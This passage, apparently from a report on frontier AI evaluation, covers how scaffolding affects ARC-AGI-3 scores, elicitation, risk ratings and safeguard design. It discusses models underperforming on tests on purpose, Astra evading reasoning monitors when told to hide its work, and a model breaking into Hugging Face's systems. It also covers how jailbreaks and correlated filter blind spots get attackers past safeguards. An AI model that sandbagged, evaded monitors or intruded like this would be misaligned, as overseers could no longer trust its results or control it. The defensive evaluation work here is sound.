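The same month, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reported a score of 95.35% for the same model on the same games. Their scaffolding, Schema, has the model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. The score is slightly inflated because they reran every game that scored below 80 with a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which a player couldn't do during the test because it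 can't see its score. Still, the reruns can hardly explain much of the rise from 13.3%.

The same model weights produced all three scores. An assessor who took 13.3% as the model's ability would have understated it by a factor of seven.

The two larger scores probably carry over to other tasks to different degrees. Keeping a model's reasoning should help with almost any long task. Schema suits games with fixed rules, which a program can reproduce exactly, but a company's network or a hospital ward is much harder to reproduce. Testers assessing a particular threat should prefer scaffolding suited to that threat over whatever did best on a general benchmark.

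### GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3% and 100%

OpenAI argued that tests should use the settings its customers get. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported ARC Prize's reply that official scores leave out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. Both positions are reasonable. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize published two scores for it. The *standard harness* gives every company's model the same minimal interface and leaves the model to decide what to write in its notes. The *provider adapter* lets a model use the memory features its developer designed, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction.

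GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning budget. With the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off, 17.5% at the low setting and 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. Astra therefore did better with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning, and the run cost less ($23,457 against $26,098).

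Astra's gains levelled off in the standard scaffolding, where the last two increases in reasoning effort added 4.5 and 3.4 points, but the same weights could do far better in different scaffolding. A tester who saw only the standard results might have concluded that the model itself was levelling off. When more budget stops helping, testers should try a different setup before drawing conclusions about the model.

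GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapter, and also gives scores with two harnesses for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the paper reports a standard score of 81.2%. ARC Prize's summary page, *Results*, lists 97.7%, which must come from another setup, presumably the adapter.

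| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The 70.3% score is evidence of how well GPT-6.2 Astra plays when it has the same minimal help as its competitors and must choose for itself what to remember. It is the better figure for comparing companies' models, and Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher under the same conditions. The other figure shows that 70.3% is only a lower bound on what GPT-6.2 Astra can do. The score also doesn't measure the weights alone, because even the standard harness sends the model each new screen and carries its notes forward.

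The 100% score is evidence of what the model can do with its developer's own memory features, which is closer to what people get when they use it in OpenAI's products. It is the right figure for claims about ability but a poor one for ranking models, because all four score near the top of the scale. With those features, GPT-6.2 Astra looks the same as GPT-6 Astra, while the standard harness shows a gain of 7.6 points between them.

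Neither score is much evidence of ability outside the games. ARC Prize describes the games as closed-ended and predictable, and does not treat Astra's result as proof of general intelligence. It also warns about comparing models with people when the model has extra tools. In a further experiment, GPT-6 Astra could write and run code, and it built a maze solver, then programs for fighting guards and predicting patrols. The human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a notepad, so a fair comparison would have to give them both.

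The 100% can't be divided into fixed shares for the model and the software. The choice of harness made a much bigger difference than the choice between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. But the model made the bigger difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, where the standard score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. The adapter also did much less for GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached only 38.3% on the public games with similar settings. The effects of scaffolding and model are closer to multiplicative than additive.

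Readers can be misled when results from different setups appear together. ARC Prize's summary page has a single unlabelled column for ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-5.6 has 7.78% and GPT-6 has 99.95%. GPT-5.6 was scored with the standard harness and GPT-6 with the adapter, so the improvement looks like 92 points, but it was 55 points with the same setup.

### Reporting three figures

A tester can avoid most of these problems by publishing results side by side for the bare model, the model with the best available scaffolding, and the model with the product's own scaffolding. "Bare" means a plain prompt and the minimum software the test needs. All three tests should use the same model version, tasks and scoring rule. For a dangerous ability, they should also use a helpful-only version, so that nobody mistakes refusals for inability.

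Testing with the best available scaffolding takes the most work. Testers should try other people's scaffolding as well as their own, as the Schema result suggests, and list what they tried. They should develop their scaffolding on practice tasks and hold back the test tasks. Designers can tune their software to the public games of ARC-AGI-3, so a high score on those games is weaker evidence than the same score on games the designers haven't seen.

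Each figure needs its budget: tokens or money per attempt, time, number of attempts, and any help from a person. It also needs the rule for combining attempts, since an average and a best of ten are different quantities. An invented report on Larch's ability to solve 50 hacking exercises might look like this:

| | Bare Larch | Best available scaffolding | Larch Chat's scaffolding |
|---|---|---|---|
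| Exercises solved | 9 | 34 | 21 |
| Tools | None | Terminal, debugger, search, notes | Browser, code sandbox |
| Attempts per exercise | 1 | 10, and any success counts | 1 |
| Budget per attempt | $2 | $50 | $5 |
| Date of test | 3 March | 20 March | 5 March |

The company's own software accounts for the difference between 9 and 21. The difference between 21 and 34 is roughly what a skilled API customer might gain by building something better. That second difference reflects better tools, a larger budget and repeated attempts, so the testers should also run the best scaffolding once per exercise at $5. If it then solves 27, the better tools account for six of the 13 extra exercises, and the larger budget and repeated attempts account for the other seven.

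The date matters because the middle figure goes out of date even if Larch doesn't change. GPT-5.6 Sol came out on 9 July 2026, and by the end of that month two groups had published much better ways of running it on the public ARC games. A launch-day report giving 13.3% as the best available result would have been honest but badly out of date within weeks.

The model's score without scaffolding or tools is worth reporting even when the other scores are higher. It is the easiest for an outsider to reproduce, and it lets readers separate progress in models from progress in scaffolding when the next version comes out.

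### OpenAI's standard for elicitation

Section 3.1 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework explains that its rules on settings, scaffolding and refusals are meant to make tests approximate the full capability that the adversary in the threat model could extract from the model. The effort put into testing therefore depends on the access that people will get. Fine-tuning the model for a test makes sense before its weights are released, because a hostile user could fine-tune it too. If users will only have a chat window, fine-tuning would measure capability that they couldn't extract, so it makes sense only if the threat model includes theft of the weights.

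The framework treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capability because a failed test covers only the setups tried, and scaffolding keeps improving afterwards. OpenAI says it allows for this uncertainty, watches for new techniques and reassesses when needed. Section 3.1 gives no figure for the allowance, so outsiders can't check whether it was big enough.

Weak scaffolding matters more because of the order of testing. OpenAI begins with automated tests, called *scalable evaluations*, and sets a score for each that would indicate a dangerous level of ability. If a model scores below those marks, the company's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model is under the threshold and recommend nothing further. OpenAI may then never run the slower and more expensive *deep dives*, such as laboratory studies and attacks by human experts. Weak scaffolding in an automated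 test can therefore end the inquiry before a deep dive catches the mistake. Reviewers should examine how well testers elicited the model's abilities in the automated tests at least as closely as in the deep dives.

A lower bound is also not enough if the model deliberately underperforms on tests. For such models, OpenAI proposes either an elicitation method that overcomes the underperformance or a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored without it. To set that upper bound, testers would need some idea of how much the model underperformed, which is hard to know.

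### Abilities that no real user would reach

With heavy elicitation, a team of specialists who have a helpful-only model, weeks of preparation and 200 attempts at each task may get results that no customer ever will. If the company restricts Larch because of those results, it makes the model less useful to honest users without making anyone safer.

The objection is right for some results. Suppose Larch produces a working laboratory protocol once in 200 attempts, and an expert picks it out. A novice couldn't pick it out, so the result is weak evidence about novices, even though the model did write the protocol. The testers should rerun the task without the expert, or ask people with the novice's training to choose. They can do the same for any other ingredient the adversary lacks, removing it and measuring how much of the ability remains. If a report lists its ingredients, readers can do part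 of this themselves.

The objection is weaker when it rests on cost. Davidson and colleagues point out that demonstrating an ability once costs very little compared with training the model. The higher running costs in their table matter to a company serving millions of people, but much less to a criminal who needs one success. Better scaffolding can also reduce running costs. GPT-6 Astra's best adapter run cost about $19,000 for the whole set of games, compared with $26,000 for its best run in the standard harness.

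The objection also depends on what counts as normal use. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent already kept the model's reasoning and used compaction. In that case the light test was the unrealistic one, because it measured the model with a worse memory than it had in the products customers were using.

On balance, heavy elicitation is the right way to support a claim that a model can't do something. If Larch fails with every advantage, it will very probably fail for a lone novice this year. A success under the same conditions proves less, and the company should find out who could repeat it before deciding on restrictions.

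Waiting to find out what better scaffolding makes possible is also risky, because techniques spread. Davidson and colleagues suggest a *safety buffer*, in which a developer adds protections before a model reaches the level of ability the developer currently considers dangerous. The buffer burdens honest users, so its size should depend on how fast scaffolding is improving for that kind of task and how soon the developer will test again. A developer that can retest every month and change what its servers allow needs only a small buffer. One that is about to publish the weights can't take them back, so its buffer has to cover every improvement in scaffolding for as long as people use the model.

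## Rating risk before and after safeguards

After measuring what Larch can do, its developer has to decide what the result implies. The largest AI companies do this by rating their models against fixed levels of danger. A developer can rate a model as if it had no safeguards or with its safeguards in place, and safeguards may make an otherwise alarming model look acceptable. OpenAI at first gave both ratings on a single scale.

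### OpenAI's two scores

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) said it would rate models low, medium, high or critical on four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, persuasion, models acting autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For these weapons, "medium" meant that the model gave experts meaningful help. "High" meant that it could help anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, to create a threat, or help an expert to develop a new one.

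OpenAI planned to run the same tests on each model with and without safeguards. The version without safeguards, which testers could also fine-tune for the misuse in question, received a *pre-mitigation* score, and the version with safeguards received a *post-mitigation* score. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its post-mitigation score was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that score was high or lower. The pre-mitigation score determined how well the company had to guard the weights, because a thief could bypass the safeguards.

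| Score before safeguards | Score after safeguards | What OpenAI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Medium | Deploy |
| High | Medium | Deploy, with stronger security |
| High | High | Keep developing, with stronger security, but not deploy |
| Critical | High | The same, with evidence that the model won't start critical-level tasks uninstructed |
| Critical | Critical | Only work that makes the model safer |

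The rule had two advantages. OpenAI had committed to it in advance, and anyone who saw the two scores could check whether the company had followed it.

However, a company could lower the after-safeguards score without making its model much safer. In the earlier example, Larch answered 12 of 100 hard virology questions correctly and its helpful-only version answered 71. Suppose the developer rates risk as "high" at 50 correct answers. The helpful-only version is well above that threshold and ordinary Larch is far below it, so the company may deploy Larch. But Larch would still score 12 on a plainly worded test even if a user could get 60 correct answers by presenting the questions as homework.

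A developer therefore had a reason to train its model to refuse questions like those in the test. Refusing the whole subject would produce the best possible score, but it would also make the model useless to vaccine researchers. Safeguards outside the model did not improve the score. OpenAI counted restricting a model to trusted customers as a possible mitigation, but a model gets the same result on a virology exam regardless of who has access to it. The score also stays the same if the company's monitoring would catch an attacker after the tenth request.

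OpenAI wanted its testers to look for the "worst known case" for the safeguarded model too, which presumably included jailbreaks. Testing this well would show how much ability a skilled attacker could recover on the day of the test. Attackers keep finding new jailbreaks, though, so the post-mitigation score was at best a lower bound on the ability they could eventually recover, just as the pre-mitigation score was a lower bound on the model's full ability. Underestimating either one makes a model look safer than it is.

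### Why OpenAI dropped the second score

OpenAI dropped the rule in version 2 of the framework, from April 2025. In the change log, OpenAI called re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach". It didn't explain the flaw there, but the likely one, as the Larch example shows, is that a model can refuse in a test and still have the ability. A different prompt, fine-tuning or theft of the weights may expose it.

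OpenAI now rates ability without refusals and examines safeguards one at a time. For each planned deployment, its staff list the ways severe harm could occur, choose safeguards against each one, and decide how to measure each safeguard and how well it must perform. They put the results in a Safeguards Report, with an assessment of the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend deployment or ask for more testing, stronger safeguards, or a more limited release. For Larch, the report might list a jailbreak by an account holder and a theft of the weights as separate routes to harm. A high refusal rate would be evidence only about the jailbreak.

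With this change, OpenAI gave up grading a model's risk after safeguards and now only judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" that risk. The Safety Advisory Group makes that judgment, OpenAI's leaders can overrule it, and the board can reverse the leaders' decision. Outsiders can dispute the reasoning but can't point to a score above a set limit. The change still seems worthwhile, because a clear rule gives false assurance when it relies on a misleading number.

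OpenAI also removed the "low" and "medium" levels, saying they played no part in its work. A critical review, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that every decent model would by then be at least "medium" but argues that the lower levels helped people think about how capable different models were. This objection has some force, because without a "medium" level, a model that narrowly misses "High" gets the same label as one that is nowhere near it, and readers have to look at the test scores to see how fast a developer's models are approaching "High".

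OpenAI also changed some of the remaining thresholds. In 2023, the "critical" level for cybersecurity required a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". The 2025 version requires this in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Astra's attacks on a browser and an operating system fit the 2025 wording much better, so its rating isn't directly comparable with ratings on the old scale.

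### What companies reported in early 2025

A month before OpenAI changed its rule, four researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argued that every company should publish test results from before and after safeguards (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*). They reviewed the main developers' disclosures and found that few had published both sets of results.

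Of the three companies, OpenAI gave the best comparison of risk before and after safeguards, because its report on the o1 model included figures for both versions on weapons-related tasks. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude 3 and 3.5 for dangerous abilities and reported whether it crossed set thresholds, but did not say how often that version still refused or publish results for the safeguarded version. Google tested only the safeguarded version of Gemini 1.5 for dangerous abilities and reported that refusals had increased, without giving a rate. Customers could also fine-tune two Gemini 1.5 models with no restrictions on the data, which made the refusals easy to remove.

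Companies that released their models' weights disclosed less, although refusals protect open models least. Meta summarized its weapons tests of Llama 3.1 in one sentence and did not specify which version it had tested. In its cybersecurity study, models that Meta described as running "without guardrails" still refused some requests. DeepSeek reported no safety tests for V3, and Alibaba reported only a brief check of how often Qwen-2 complied with harmful requests.

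Outside testers at the UK's AI Safety Institute and the nonprofit METR mostly worked through the API, so they were testing models with their safeguards on. Bowen and colleagues therefore want government agencies to have access to versions without safeguards. They also say that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, then in its second draft, required developers to compare a model's risk with and without safeguards.

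### Ability and refusal together

Bowen and colleagues define four cases by combining what a model can do without safeguards with how it responds to dangerous requests once it has them:

| Ability without safeguards | Response with safeguards | Release they consider reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Not dangerous | Refuses | API, and probably open weights |
| Not dangerous | Often complies | May be safe to deploy, but the next model needs better safeguards |
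| Dangerous | Refuses | API with restrictions; no access to weights; fine-tuning only behind highly reliable safeguards |
| Dangerous | Often complies | None until the safeguards are stronger |

Testers needed both measurements to choose the right row. They could not decide whether the company could publish a model's weights just by knowing that the model refused harmful requests, or whether an API was safe just by knowing that the model was dangerous.

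As a demonstration, they applied it to o1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They had no helpful-only versions of these models, so they measured ability with WMDP-Chem, a set of about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry that is relevant to weapons but harmless enough that models almost never refuse to answer. As a check, they fine-tuned models from the open Llama 3 family to stop refusing. Refusals fell sharply while accuracy on the chemistry questions held steady, which supports the view that refusal training hides an ability without removing it.

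To measure refusal, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests that sounded more like they came from someone trying to make a weapon. A safety filter, Llama Guard, classed 39 of these requests as unsafe. The researchers put those 39 to the four models and used an automated grader to judge whether each answer helped. Their later summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), gives the cut-offs they used, 60% accuracy and 20% compliance, and calls them arbitrary.

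| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests answered | Conclusion at those cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | Stronger safeguards before any deployment |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% | API release, with the weights well guarded |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% | Perhaps safe even with open weights |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% | Perhaps safe even with open weights |

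Developers have since replaced all four models, and these figures aren't evidence about their successors. GPT-4o and o1 did about equally well on the chemistry questions, but GPT-4o answered roughly 20 of the 39 dangerous requests and o1 only four to six. A report on ability alone would not have shown this difference.

The conclusions about Claude and Gemini are much less secure. Claude scored five points below the cut-off, but the test gives only a lower bound on ability, and better prompts or tools might well have closed the gap. The conclusions depend just as much on where the cut-off is set. At 80%, all four models would count as low in ability, and GPT-4o's problem would become a warning about future models instead of a reason to hold it back. Bowen and colleagues also describe no attempt to jailbreak the models, so the compliance rates are closer to what a careless user would get than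 what a determined one would. They recommend testing resistance to jailbreaks separately.

A developer that relies on refusals also needs to measure what its model can do, because otherwise it wouldn't know how much damage could follow if the model were jailbroken or stolen. If a developer has shown that its model can't do anything dangerous, one could object that it needn't also show that the model refuses. Bowen and colleagues answer that refusal tests on a harmless model show whether the developer's safeguards will be ready for a dangerous one. That is a good reason to run the tests, but a weaker reason to delay the harmless model.

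This proposal is compatible with OpenAI's change of mind. Bowen and colleagues want to know how often a safeguarded model complies with dangerous requests and how hard its safeguards are to defeat. Neither measurement requires a second ability score, though they praised OpenAI for publishing one.

### What the 2026 ratings describe

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now all define levels of model ability and judge safeguards separately. But they set the levels at different points, so a reader can't translate one company's rating into another's. The differences are clearest in biology.

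OpenAI's "High" level and Anthropic's CB-1, the lower of its two levels for chemical and biological weapons, both concern help for people with basic technical training. OpenAI's level covers help in creating known threats, while Anthropic's also requires help in deploying the weapon, which must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model that helped a novice make a small amount of a known poison might be rated High without reaching CB-1.

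The upper levels differ more. OpenAI's "Critical" level covers a model that can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, as well as the fully automated production described earlier. To reach CB-2, a model has to replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could do everything from designing the agent to releasing it, and the harm has to be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model that let a leading virologist design a new pathogen, but couldn't replace that virologist, could therefore be Critical for OpenAI and still be below CB-2.

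Anthropic also revised its threshold for new weapons (CB-2) in May 2026, "to better track the threat model of concern". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording was about helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic called the change a clarification. The new threshold may be harder to meet, because replacing an expert is probably harder than assisting a team that already has one. Anyone comparing CB-2 ratings from before and after that date should check which wording Anthropic applied.

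Google and OpenAI use the word "critical" for different levels of risk. Google's Critical Capability Levels describe models "absent mitigation measures", and a model that reaches one for misuse needs adequate safeguards before external release. OpenAI's High level is the equivalent, while its Critical level is for unprecedented threats and requires safeguards even during development. A report that a Google model reached a critical level may therefore be much less alarming than the same report about an OpenAI model. In April 2026, not long after OpenAI dropped its own lower levels, Google added Tracked Capability Levels for significant risks that appear at lower levels of ability.

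OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU law, has a second scale of three "risk tiers", which mostly describe a model's ability rather than its risk. Tiers 2 and 3 for weapons and cyberattacks closely match High and Critical, and Tier 1 covers much of what OpenAI used to call low and medium. The framework's threshold for severe harm is also far lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, compared with thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, in the Preparedness Framework.

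| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2 (April 2025), with a revision announced | 3.4 (July 2026) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Levels of ability | High and Critical | CB-1 and CB-2 for chemical and biological weapons; other thresholds elsewhere | Tracked and Critical Capability Levels |
| Verdict after safeguards | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Overall level of risk, in a Risk Report | Residual risk is "acceptable" |
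| Effect of rivals' models | May relax safeguards, under conditions | Stricter measures depend on the rest of the industry | A factor in judging residual risk |

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic don't grade the risk that remains after safeguards, and their verdicts can all depend partly on what competitors do. Google reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own adds little risk. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic used to promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever others did. It now separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says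 it can't commit to following alone.

As a result, a company could refuse to release Larch in March and approve it in June, with no change to Larch or its safeguards, because a competitor had released something worse. This has some logic, since a determined criminal would use the competitor's model instead. But a verdict of "acceptable" can then reflect low standards elsewhere, so a good report would separate the risk that a model poses by itself from the risk that it adds. The outside review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new tracked levels but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited accountability to outsiders. That criticism applies especially to judgments about what rivals' models add.

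### When a developer can't rule a level out

Quick tests are often better at showing that a model is below a threshold than that it is above one. If Larch can't answer basic questions about growing viruses, even with good tools, it is unlikely to guide a novice through making one. If it answers them all, it may still fail at the practical work, and finding out could take a laboratory study lasting months. Meanwhile, the developer can give the model a *precautionary rating*, treating it as over the threshold until there is evidence that it isn't. OpenAI says it has done this when it couldn't rule out that a model had reached a new level, "even in the absence of direct evidence".

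OpenAI gave Astra a precautionary rating before a confirmed one. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity for Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on preliminary tests and expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

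In further testing, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score can't show how much further an ability extends, and OpenAI was also concerned that Astra had seen some of the material during training, so it built the test described earlier, which uses newer browser flaws. After that test and the expert-led assessment, OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the threshold.

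Two days later, OpenAI released Astra to the public along with its *Safety overview* (2026). The 2023 rule might also have allowed this, since a model rated critical before safeguards could be released if it scored medium afterwards. But OpenAI now has to produce different evidence. The overview reported better resistance to jailbreaks and better behaviour within authorised limits. It also reported a setback, which was that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors that read its reasoning when testers instructed it to hide what it was doing. A single post-mitigation score would not have shown both the improvements and the setback.

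OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored, and its stricter rules delayed research. But underestimating a model can do more harm than these precautions. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face's systems. Constantin reports, citing OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. When protections depend on a rating, a rating that is too low removes protections that are needed. A precautionary rating is therefore a sensible default for dangers on this scale, especially if the developer can lift the restrictions later.

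A developer that applies safeguards as a precaution can leave open whether the model needed them. Once the safeguards are in place, the company has little commercial reason to pay for a study that might only confirm they were necessary. The public then doesn't learn whether the model is dangerous, and nobody finds out how good the quick tests were. A system card should therefore state whether the company found that the model meets a threshold, could not rule it out, or ruled it out, and what evidence would change the rating. "Treated as High" means only that the company applied the safeguards for High. Counting such models as proven cases would exaggerate how quickly dangerous abilities are spreading.

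OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for a halt to further development of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards that meet a "Critical standard", but it doesn't define that standard, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out at the time. The standard was still undefined in August, when OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra and continued the rest under tighter controls. Whether that satisfied the rule depends on whether those controls met the standard.

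OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. When it announced the revision on 18 August, it said it needed a broader approach, covering monitoring, alignment and security throughout training as well as deployment. Two weeks later, it rated Astra under the 2025 definitions.

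## Deciding how much credit safeguards deserve

Once a model is above a capability threshold, its developer has to argue that its safeguards will contain the danger. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists three claims that can support this argument for malicious users. *Robustness* means they can't get dangerous help from the model. *Usage monitoring* means the company will stop those who do get it before they cause an unacceptable amount of harm. *Trust-based access* means the people who have access won't use it to cause severe harm. OpenAI considers the risk sufficiently reduced when each plausible known route to severe harm is addressed by at least one of these claims.

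### The evidence each claim needs

A developer can make a model robust by training it to refuse or removing dangerous knowledge from it. OpenAI's suggested evidence of robustness includes attacks by experts and automated tools, with success measured against the resources they used. This is more informative than a refusal rate, because if Larch Chat refuses 98% of a set of dangerous requests, an attacker only has to find something in the other 2% and keep using it. The hours skilled testers needed to find a working jailbreak better reflect the effort an attacker would need.

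OpenAI also lists jailbreaks found in earlier deployments through monitoring or outside reports. But a shortage of outside reports is weak evidence that safeguards work. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, independent researchers who find jailbreaks face inconsistent reporting channels and confidentiality agreements that suppress publication. Some may not report at all, because looking for harmful outputs breaks the developers' usage policies.

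A developer that relies on usage monitoring accepts that some misuse will get past the model, so it needs to know what share of dangerous activity its monitors detect (*recall*) and what share of their alerts are correct (*precision*). When precision is low, staff spend time on false alarms and take longer to reach the real ones. OpenAI's list of evidence also includes the speed of its human reviewers, the time it takes to patch a new jailbreak, and how many accounts testers can create without detection.

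How quickly a company must detect misuse depends on the threat model. If someone needs months of help to grow a pathogen, the company has months to notice. Hacking can be much quicker. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and built a working attack within 12 hours. A monitoring team that reads alerts the next morning would be too late to stop an attack like that.

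For trust-based access, OpenAI suggests identity checks, existing relationships with customers, and measures that stop banned users from coming back. The only evidence it lists for this claim is widening access gradually while watching for abuse. This omits other checks a developer should make, such as how often testers with false credentials get through the vetting. An honest customer's account can also be compromised. OpenAI counts this among the risks of Astra, and requires stronger account security from individuals who use Daybreak Blue, its programme for vetted cybersecurity defenders.

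Evaluators have mostly concentrated on robustness. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines misuse safeguards as technical interventions, which could leave out the staff who answer alerts and vet applicants. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published by the research centre GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. It adds that current evaluations largely cover model-level safeguards and don't address access controls or monitoring after release.

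### Joining the claims into an argument

OpenAI combines these claims in the Safeguards Report described earlier, which matches each route to harm with the safeguards against it. The report is a kind of *safety case*, which is a structured argument supported by evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Every route needs its own answer, so a great deal of evidence about one can't make up for a gap in another. Suppose that helpful-only Larch can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, and its developer wants to release Larch Chat with a separate programme for vetted biologists. Its argument, with invented results, might look like this:

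| Route to harm | Claim | Evidence | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer persuades Larch Chat to help | Robustness | Specialists attack the shipped product for 300 hours and find no reusable jailbreak | Jailbreaks that take longer to find |
| A customer finds a jailbreak and uses it for months | Usage monitoring | Staff suspend 19 of 20 testers posing as such customers within two days | People who ask rarely or spread their questions over many accounts |
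| An impostor joins the programme for biologists | Trust-based access | The programme accepts one of 40 testers with false credentials | Stolen accounts |
| A thief copies the weights | None of the three | Tests of the company's security | Everything that Larch can do |

None of the three claims covers theft, which OpenAI handles through security controls. The forum post *ai companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* criticizes OpenAI for not saying which kinds of attackers its security could stop. The system card's public summary of the Safeguards Report for Astra lists many security measures but doesn't say this either.

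Anthropic structures its argument about a different danger in a similar way. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, deals with *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims that its developer didn't intend. The report divides the company's case into eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others are about the models' tendencies or how likely safeguards are to prevent harm, and the seventh is that the company has considered the right threats. OpenAI's formula also depends on a claim like this, because the formula covers only known routes.

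With numbered claims, a reader can see how much the argument relies on each one. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and undetected. If they did, it thinks catastrophic harm would be only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Its reassurance about this danger therefore depends mainly on the first judgment and much less on safeguards.

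### Two filters and a persistent attacker

Developers usually defend a model with several safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses. This helps less when the safeguards fail on the same requests.

Suppose Larch Chat has two filters, and each misses one dangerous request in 10. Out of 1,000 dangerous requests, the first filter misses 100. If the filters fail independently, the second catches 90 of those and 10 get through, which is 1%. But if the filters share most of their blind spots, the second might miss 60 of the 100, and 6% get through. In general,

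share that gets past both = (share the first misses) × (share of those that the second also misses)

The second filter misses one request in 10 overall in both cases, so the developer has to test the filters together to find out which case it is in.

Filters are likely to share blind spots if the developer trained them on the same examples or built them on the same model. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its filters so that their failures are less correlated. It also uses *activation classifiers*, which check the model's internal activity for warning signs instead of its text. These are good reasons to expect less overlap, but only testing the safeguards together can show how much remains.

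An attacker can also try more than once. If the safeguards miss 1% of attempts, the earlier formula for repeated attempts gives the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. If the company bans the account after 10 tries, the chance falls to about 10%.

| | Banned after 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Independent filters, 1% get through | 10% | 63% |
| Shared blind spots, 6% get through | 46% | 99.8% |

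Banning accounts helps a lot in the first row, but an attacker who can open 10 accounts gets the 100 tries back. How much a ban helps therefore depends on how hard it is to open another account, which is why OpenAI's evidence for monitoring includes testers' attempts to create accounts. Identity checks belong to the claim about trust, but they also strengthen the monitoring claim.

Bans also depend on the company noticing the attempts. Blocked requests are a useful warning, and an attacker who fails 99 times in 100 produces plenty of them, but someone who finds a way past the filter stops producing them. If the company uses the same filter to decide which accounts look suspicious, its monitoring will fail at the same time as its blocking.

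Some harms require an attacker to get past safeguards many times. If an attacker needs five separate answers and each try has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance of getting all five within 10 tries is about one in 40 million. OpenAI reasons this way about biology. It is less worried about a single response that gets past one layer of defence, because it expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps.

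This reasoning fails against a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that works on many different requests. Once the attacker has one, getting a second answer takes little extra effort, and the chance of getting five is close to the chance of getting one. The calculation can also exaggerate the danger, because repeated tries are rarely independent. The percentages above are useful for comparing designs but are poor forecasts. A developer needs testers who adapt as they go to learn what a determined attacker could do.

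### Cost to defeat

Another way to express the strength of safeguards is the amount an attacker would have to spend to defeat them. For a single dangerous answer, and ignoring what the attacker learns along the way,

expected cost ≈ (cost per try + cost of an account / tries per account) / share of tries that get through

Suppose an attacker pays 10 cents per try and $20 for each new account, and accounts are banned after 10 tries. If the filters together miss 1% of tries, one harmful answer costs about $210 on average, compared with about $10 without bans. If the filters mostly miss the same tries, so that the combined miss rate is 6%, the cost with bans falls to about $35.

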